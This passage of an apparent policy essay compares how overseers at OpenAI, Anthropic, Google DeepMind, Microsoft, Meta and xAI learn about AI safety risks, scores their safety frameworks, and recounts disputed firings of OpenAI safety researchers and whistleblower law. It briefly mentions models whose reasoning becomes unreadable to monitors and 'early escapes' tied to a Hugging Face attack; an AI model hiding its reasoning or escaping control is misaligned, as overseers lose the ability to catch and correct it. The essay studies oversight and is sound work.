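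Overseers could learn more about the trust's power from events than from documents. If the trustees declined to re-elect a director after a disputed release, and the founders and employees let that decision stand, it would be hard to call the trust powerless. The trust's four seats would not amount to control if board minutes showed that the Class T directors usually heard about risky releases after the launch, and the trustees even later.

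## What overseers can find out at Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and how the structures compare

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit or trust that appoints directors to protect a safety mission. Their directors oversee much larger businesses, so they have to divide their attention between the dangers of AI models and advertising, cloud computing or rockets. The companies differ in who elects the directors and in what access they have promised directors beyond the usual right to inspect records.

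### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models, and both companies belong to Alphabet, which is publicly listed. DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014, and its founders later spent years trying to regain some independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

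DeepMind has internal councils instead. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council's co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the council on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Google DeepMind (2025) says this body, the AGI Safety Council, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. These leaders know the technology well, but they are executives of the division that builds the models. Google's accounts don't make clear whether Alphabet's outside directors see what the councils find.

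The AGI Futures Council is closer to the board. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says it consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, and advises both the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google doesn't name the directors on it. Alphabet's ten directors include its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, so the directors on the council could all be insiders. DeepMind's Launch Review forum, rather than the council, approves models, and Google doesn't list the forum's members either.

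Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could cause serious harm. When a model reaches one, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model outside the company. This body can also let Google skip the full capability assessment for small private releases. The framework doesn't identify the body, and its section on governance is three sentences long.

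In the blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the framework's earlier warning levels and stronger security, but objects that Google doesn't explain who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is also a practical problem for directors, who won't know whose minutes to ask for if they don't know which body accepted a risk.

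### What Alphabet's directors may ask for

The directors' own powers are much clearer. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), seven of the ten directors are independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. The independent directors regularly meet without management, and board committees can hire outside advisers without management's consent. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which can investigate any matter it thinks necessary with "full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees". Access to employees adds usefully to a director's statutory right to records. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, other directors may attend the committee's meetings.

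On paper, Alphabet has given the committee the outside experts and access to staff that Weber expected executives to resist. This is slight evidence against his prediction, but a better test is whether the committee uses them to examine a subject that embarrasses management.

The committee met once in 2025, which is unremarkable because it was created in October. But its members have little time to spare, since the same three directors make up the audit committee, which met thirteen times that year. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the pay committee and is president of the software company Salesforce. The new committee's listed duties cover legal, policy, reputational and operational risks but not the safety of AI models, so it may not consider a test result part of its job.

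Alphabet's board depends on management's reports for routine information, including an annual assessment of risks across the company. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams that handle responsible AI development, legal matters, risk and compliance. He is also the corporate secretary, who usually handles a board's papers. Directors who relied only on routine papers could therefore hear about safety mainly from one executive's staff, though there is no sign that Walker misuses his position.

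Alphabet also says it keeps an auditable record of all its AI models and applications, which could help directors work out which documents to ask for. But Alphabet describes the record as tracking where data came from and how the company used it. The record would help the committee much more if it also listed every safety test.

Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so together they can elect or remove every director. Because the board chooses the chief executive, Pichai ultimately answers to two large owners with technical knowledge. He is therefore less secure than the managers Berle and Means described, who faced only scattered shareholders. The founders' power over him helps outsiders who worry about safety only if the founders share the worry.

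In 2026 Alphabet shareholders voted on a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The investor group SHARE (2026) urged them to support it. Supporters complained in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that charter changes in October 2025 had removed the committees' oversight of civil and human rights. The board opposed the proposal, which received about 3.7% of the votes. A separate proposal to give every share one vote received about 31%.

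Assuming the founders voted against both proposals, the one for equal voting won roughly two-thirds or more of the other votes, while the one for AI oversight won at most about a tenth. The founders' control therefore explains why the equal voting proposal failed, but not why the AI oversight proposal did. Most other shareholders seem to have been content with the board's existing arrangements, or to have thought that AI oversight didn't belong in a charter.

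### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Like Google, other AI companies often describe their governance vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that twelve companies had published for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

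A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject, and could score up to 100%. A score of 50% meant the framework gave decent information with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic's 34% was the highest. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than for any other group of criteria. Weak governance commitments are harder to excuse than weak risk measurement, because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for measuring AI risks don't exist yet.

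The scores most relevant to oversight were:

| Company | All governance criteria | Board risk committee | Other oversight body | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
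| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Among the other six companies, Naver matched OpenAI's 90% for a board risk committee, and G42 scored 90% for outside audit. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so that score deserves some caution.

The frameworks are much better at describing how executives make decisions than who checks those decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, but nine scored 10% or less for a board risk committee. Stelling and colleagues also found that chief executives usually kept substantial discretion. One would expect these results if executives dominate such decisions, but the study scored documents and did not observe the decisions themselves.

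A company may follow a practice that its framework doesn't mention, so a low score is better evidence that outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to than that the practice is missing. Google DeepMind scored 10% for internal audit, yet Alphabet has internal auditors and an audit committee that reviews the significant issues they raise. It is unclear whether those auditors examine model safety. OpenAI scored zero for an oversight body beyond the board, although the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's entire board.

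The choice of documents can also change a company's ranking. Stelling and colleagues, who rewarded Meta's more explicit written commitments, scored it slightly higher overall than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch considered a broader range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The study that gave Anthropic 75% for its trust scored the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version provided for the trustees to receive a report on a model's safeguards, with internal and outside feedback, before Anthropic deployed the model. This is a more useful right than an adviser normally has, but it came from a company policy, which the board could change after consulting the trust. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, too late for the study to score the new one.

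### Microsoft's auditors

Microsoft had the highest score of the twelve for internal audit. Its framework comes under its wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would judge how well safeguards work or only check that staff had followed the procedure. A model with weak safeguards could pass the second kind of audit.

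Microsoft was also the clearest about who is responsible for each risk, because its framework specifies which kinds of senior executive have the authority to manage them. The company also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though the framework doesn't clearly define the job. The framework commits Microsoft to retesting models at least every six months, since new tools and further training can make a model more capable after release.

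These are mostly arrangements among executives and their staff. The framework received little or no credit for a board risk committee, so it doesn't establish which outside directors would be told about an alarming result. No shareholder controls Microsoft, which makes it the closest of the six companies to the ones Berle and Means studied. Its directors don't owe their seats to a founder and can dismiss the chief executive, but they can use that independence only if they learn of a problem.

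### Meta's founder and its Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is its chief executive and chair, and his special shares give him a majority of the shareholder votes. The directors can formally dismiss him, but he can then replace them. A director who sued for a test result, as Jason Kalisman sued for records at Morgans Hotel Group, might get it, but Zuckerberg could then vote her off the board at the next election.

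Meta also has an Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, separate from its board of directors, who review decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider policy recommendations. The Oversight Board does not decide whether new AI models are safe to release. Still, the arrangement shows that a founder-controlled company can choose to give outsiders the final say on a defined kind of decision.

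Shareholders have had less success. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised such issues at annual meetings. The activists knew enough to object but lacked the votes, so more information would have helped only if it had changed Zuckerberg's mind or attracted a regulator.

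Meta's framework scored fairly well on how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. It commits Meta to stopping development if safeguards fail, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta must therefore judge whether a rival product already makes the same harm possible, and the framework mentions a leadership team but no board committee to check that judgement. It also involves outside experts "where relevant", leaving Meta to decide when to consult them.

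### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) explains that xAI first merged with the social network X, and SpaceX then acquired the combined business. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public. Musk is its chief executive and chief technical officer, and also chairs its nine-member board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

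Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX before its listing. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that his Class B shares would let him elect a majority of the board as long as he held most of the votes in that class. He would also elect the remaining directors as long as he held a majority of all votes. Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. It quotes a letter in which overseers of investment funds pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

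Like Anthropic, SpaceX counts as a controlled company, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees. According to Multibagg AI, a weak source, SpaceX must still have a fully independent audit committee, which fits Nasdaq's usual rules. That committee could be a useful place to report bad news, but its main task is financial reporting.

This differs from executive dominance in the strict sense, where an executive undermines the directors' formal power to dismiss him. SpaceX's directors have no such power over Musk. An outside director who discovered a dangerous test result could try to persuade him, resign or, where the law allowed it, tell a regulator. She would also have to divide her attention among rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI developer.

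xAI's framework gives her little help. In the 2025 evaluation it scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and 10% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model. It commits xAI only to the possibility of a temporary shutdown, and only if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". It did earn 50% for risk culture, partly because xAI may survey employees about future developments, and it was the only framework to specify levels of access for outside reviewers.

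xAI's conduct also shows why a written commitment can't be taken as proof of a practice. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published the next month, left the thresholds out. All of this happened before SpaceX took over, so xAI's internal rules may have changed since.

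### Six companies side by side

In the table, "undisclosed" means that neither the framework evaluation nor the other sources cited for that company describe the right, though the company may have granted it privately. Entries marked "2025" come from the frameworks in that evaluation, and the companies have since revised some of them.

| Company | Who appoints the overseers | Who can remove the chief executive | Overseers' right to information | Direct channel from safety staff | Independent verification |
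|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors | The company's board | Directors may inspect records; the safety committee's chair receives the company directors' regular papers | None promised in the 2025 memorandum | Outside security audits and tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework (2025) |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders can decide the other three | A majority of the board | Directors may inspect records; policy gave trustees safety reports (2025), but the trust agreement is unpublished | Anonymous reports to the executive in charge of the safety policy, and to directors if they concern that executive (2025) | Roughly yearly outside review of procedure, not of results (2025) |
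| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes | Alphabet's board | Directors may inspect records; the risk committee also has access to employees | Undisclosed for safety; the audit committee oversees anonymous complaints about accounting | Outside evaluators tested Gemini 3, but Google decides when to involve them |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, none of whom has control | The board | Directors may inspect records; further rights undisclosed | Undisclosed | Internal audit, with an unclear scope (2025) |
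| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most of the votes | The board formally, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Directors may inspect records; further rights undisclosed | Undisclosed | Outside experts at Meta's discretion (2025) |
| xAI | Musk, through his SpaceX shares | Musk | Directors may inspect records; further rights undisclosed | Undisclosed | Levels of access for outside reviewers, but no commitment to an audit (2025) |

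A company's legal form determines who appoints the overseers and who can dismiss the chief executive, but it explains much less about what overseers can find out. Access beyond a director's basic right to records depends on specific written rights. Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit company with no mission entity, yet its risk committee has a stronger written right to question employees than the memorandum gives OpenAI's safety committee. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations with mission entities, but they give those entities information in quite different ways.

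An overseer's access is most secure when it is written into a document that the company can't change alone. Alphabet's board can rewrite its committees' charters, as it did in October 2025, and Anthropic can revise its safety policy. OpenAI would find it harder to drop the rights in its memorandum, because it made those commitments to two state attorneys general.

Structure also affects how much an overseer can do with the information. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release until executives answer its questions, while a SpaceX director has to persuade Musk. Alphabet's committee is somewhere between the two because it has wide access but no published power to stop a model. An outsider could learn more about its influence from how often it has interviewed DeepMind's testers without their managers than from its charter.

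## Can safety staff reach the board without going through executives?

An interview without the manager present helps a director only if the tester feels free to talk. Some OpenAI employees took worries about weak security to senior executives and directors even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Anyone can email a director, but getting the director to act is harder, and so is keeping one's job if executives object.

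### What executives control

A safety researcher usually answers to a team leader, who answers to an executive, who answers to the chief executive. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had a vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. An executive with both jobs has to weigh a safety team's objection against the research schedule before anyone above her hears of it. There are still good reasons to combine the jobs, because the people who train a model know it best, and a separate safety team may hear about a design change too late to object.

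Executives also decide how much computing power a team gets, and safety research on large models needs a lot of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as 20% of the company's total, which would be a much bigger commitment if that total grew. After a fivefold increase, 20% of the original amount would be only 4% of the new total.

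The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote in a public thread that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman didn't answer the complaint about resources in their reply, which said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model and that releases could wait if necessary.

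OpenAI closed the team the same month, saying it wanted to integrate the researchers more deeply across its research. Closing it may well have put safety specialists closer to the most important models, but it also made the promise harder to check. With a separate team, a director could have asked each quarter what share of the promised computing power the team had used. Once the work is spread over a dozen groups, executives have to decide what counts as safety research before anyone can calculate that share.

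Managers can also grant or withdraw access to documents. For years, anyone who could see OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of The Indian Express' sources. It had reason to worry about insiders, as on 13 October the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But with tighter security, somebody has to choose which safety staff still need to see a given project, and an executive who finds a researcher troublesome could cite security as the reason for ending her access.

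Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024 partly because he thought the company restricted his publishing too much. He had helped write some of its publication rules and thought it reasonable for a company to have them. If a company blocks a researcher's paper, she can still tell colleagues what she found, but outside experts can't confirm it, so a director who hears about it has only her account and her manager's to judge by.

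Finally, executives can dismiss people. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protection, points out that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. An honest employer would also find it very hard to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation.

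### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he lost his job partly because he wrote to the board. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing the company's secrets. He said colleagues and some of the leadership found it useful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. By his account, this angered executives, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

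OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that they were accused of leaking information after an internal investigation, though it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also says OpenAI told him that it fired him instead of warning him because of the security memo. The company has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

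Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a real complaint about a document and still respond more harshly because the employee has annoyed his managers. The warning is the part most worth checking, and a director could ask to see it at any time. If OpenAI has a written warning on file that reprimands him for sending a memo to directors, then it treated contact with the board as misconduct, whatever its reasons for dismissing him later.

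### The exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI could also pressure departing employees. *Vox* reported that month that the company asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that allowed such clawbacks and bore his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a busy chief executive can sign papers without noticing every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

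These agreements also affected what directors could learn. People who have just left a company are among its directors' best sources because their former managers no longer decide their pay. In early 2024, when OpenAI's new board members were overseeing WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, some recently departed employees had signed away the right to criticise the company. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* reported that the review also gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

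In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal acts, although many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

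### How OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

In the most important recent case, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

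All three worried that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff can read it to catch misbehaviour. Some new designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. In August Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such models. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that, with OpenAI's permission, he discussed a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation, so Korbak was in touch with him too.

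On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company called the three to separate meetings at two o'clock and dismissed them.

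Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Both men also say the company cited their disappearing messages.

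Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the contents, but she says she didn't share them.

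### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and posted the letter publicly on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being The Information's source. They argued that they had followed the norms of the time, while the company was making its rules for the METR investigation as it went along. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI could tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October.

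They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", and said nobody at OpenAI had ever put that allegation to them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the inquiry had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they agreed with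 the letter that models need to stay monitorable. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers had written to the bodies that oversee safety, but executives in charge of research responded publicly. The Safety and Security Committee does not seem to have done so. It may have looked into the matter privately, and it would have good reason to, because two of the three researchers had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's worst known safety failure.

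On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, responded by sending Altman eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. No reply from OpenAI seems to have become public. The Democrats were then in the minority, so they could not compel answers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won both houses in November. From January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

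In their letter, the Democrats also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is right, executives had been warned by spring about the conditions for the attack, even if they had not heard about the early escapes. Nobody outside the company knows whether a director heard the warning. A direct line to the Safety and Security Committee would have been most useful at that point.

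### What outsiders can't verify about the dismissals

The largest gap is that OpenAI has not described the breach. It could be protecting the researchers' privacy or security secrets, or hiding a weak case. thezvi suggests that it is also silent because it gave Aschenbrenner an explicit reason for firing him in 2024 and looked worse for it. Privacy would explain keeping the details from the public, but not from the three researchers themselves, who say they never got a written account of what information they had mishandled.

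The Signal messages may have disappeared from every phone, in which case neither side can show what they contained. This weakens the researchers' position, even though Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Sutskever also used a disappearing format when he sent the board his memo about Altman in 2023, which shows that people with honest reasons use such messages when they fear discovery.

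OpenAI's motive is even harder to establish. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. But he had previously written in public that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of development, so public criticism alone was evidently not enough to get someone fired. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders more than most critics did. This fits both explanations, because anyone investigating a leak would naturally look at them first, and so would an executive who wanted to limit what outsiders learn. Weber would have expected executives to be much less concerned about staff who complain than about staff who help outside experts see the files.

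Anyone with access to the company's records could check several other claims, including the wording and date of the rules on Signal. If Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt, there should be a message or a witness, and there are probably tickets for Wang's requests to the IT department. The board member Balesni says he discussed his proposal with could confirm or deny the conversation. A director could check most of this in a few days, and could ask the three for their side.

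So far, the evidence is too thin to call the dismissals retaliation, but they may discourage staff from speaking up either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but one would expect that fear after three colleagues left on the same afternoon without learning which rule they broke. Clear written rules would reduce the fear without weakening security much, because staff would know what they may say.

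### Legal protection for reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing to a legal route around managers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI developer may not punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

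The protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so talking to METR or Greenblatt would probably not count as a protected disclosure. A concern that models in general are becoming harder to monitor might also be too broad to qualify as a specific danger.

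Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. Every month, the company must update the person who made a report on what it is doing in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any of them accused in a report.

Staff can bypass the chain of command this way because the law requires directors to receive the report even if a manager objects. But executives normally see the report too, and the company can attach its own response before a director reads it. The report can also take up to a quarter to reach directors. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber test on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had used the channel that day, the report could have met every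 legal deadline and still reached directors after the attack.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has an easier task than usual. She has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI could not meet that standard by citing a breach of trust without describing it. But these rules apply only if SB 53 protected her report.

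European law protects employees who report to public authorities. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel and to give feedback within about three months. Employees may also go straight to a regulator and, in limited circumstances, to the press. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the act. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, also promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about serious risks. These protections are useful to an employee in Paris, but an employee fired in San Francisco probably could not use them to get her job back.

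Congress has yet to pass a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, not only reports of lawbreaking, which would address one of the main complaints in the 2024 open letter. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and that if she suffered retaliation, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay.

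The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups later wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If both houses don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

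Under Delaware law, the *Caremark* duty gives a director who has received a specific, dated, written report a personal reason to follow it up, which she would not have if the concern had stopped at a vice president.

### The companies' own channels

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy includes an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may make legally protected disclosures. It does little to help someone who wants to discuss a worry with an outside expert before deciding whether it is serious enough to report, which is roughly what Balesni says he was doing.

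Anthropic has a channel specifically for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to send any report about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

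The exception for the officer is sensible but too narrow. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. If a tester believed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had approved a release that broke the policy, her complaint would go to Kaplan because it wasn't about him. Kaplan has worked with Amodei for years. He might handle the complaint properly, but the tester would have to trust him to do so. She wouldn't have to rely on him if complaints about any senior executive went straight to an outside director.

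Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It had its own reason to do this, because some former employees had signed such clauses. In July 2024 it acknowledged this and said it would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Outside assessors may become another channel, although OpenAI's first agreements limit how they can use what staff tell them. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang fears employees will be too afraid to tell assessors what is going on.

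### Risk officers at banks

Nobody has measured whether a direct line to the board makes AI companies safer, but researchers have studied a similar question at banks. Many banks have a chief risk officer, a senior executive who monitors how much the bank could lose and can challenge the people making loans and trades. The financial crisis of 2007–08 tested this arrangement, because many banks suffered heavy losses at about the same time.

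In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared 372 American banks. They recorded whether a bank had a chief risk officer among its top executives and whether that officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. They looked at share returns and return on equity during the crisis, controlling for board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding.

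Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board lost significantly less. The usual measures of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. That fits what happened at Enron and Tyco.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli followed 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of the strength of each one's risk function. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, or earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often or had a member with banking experience.

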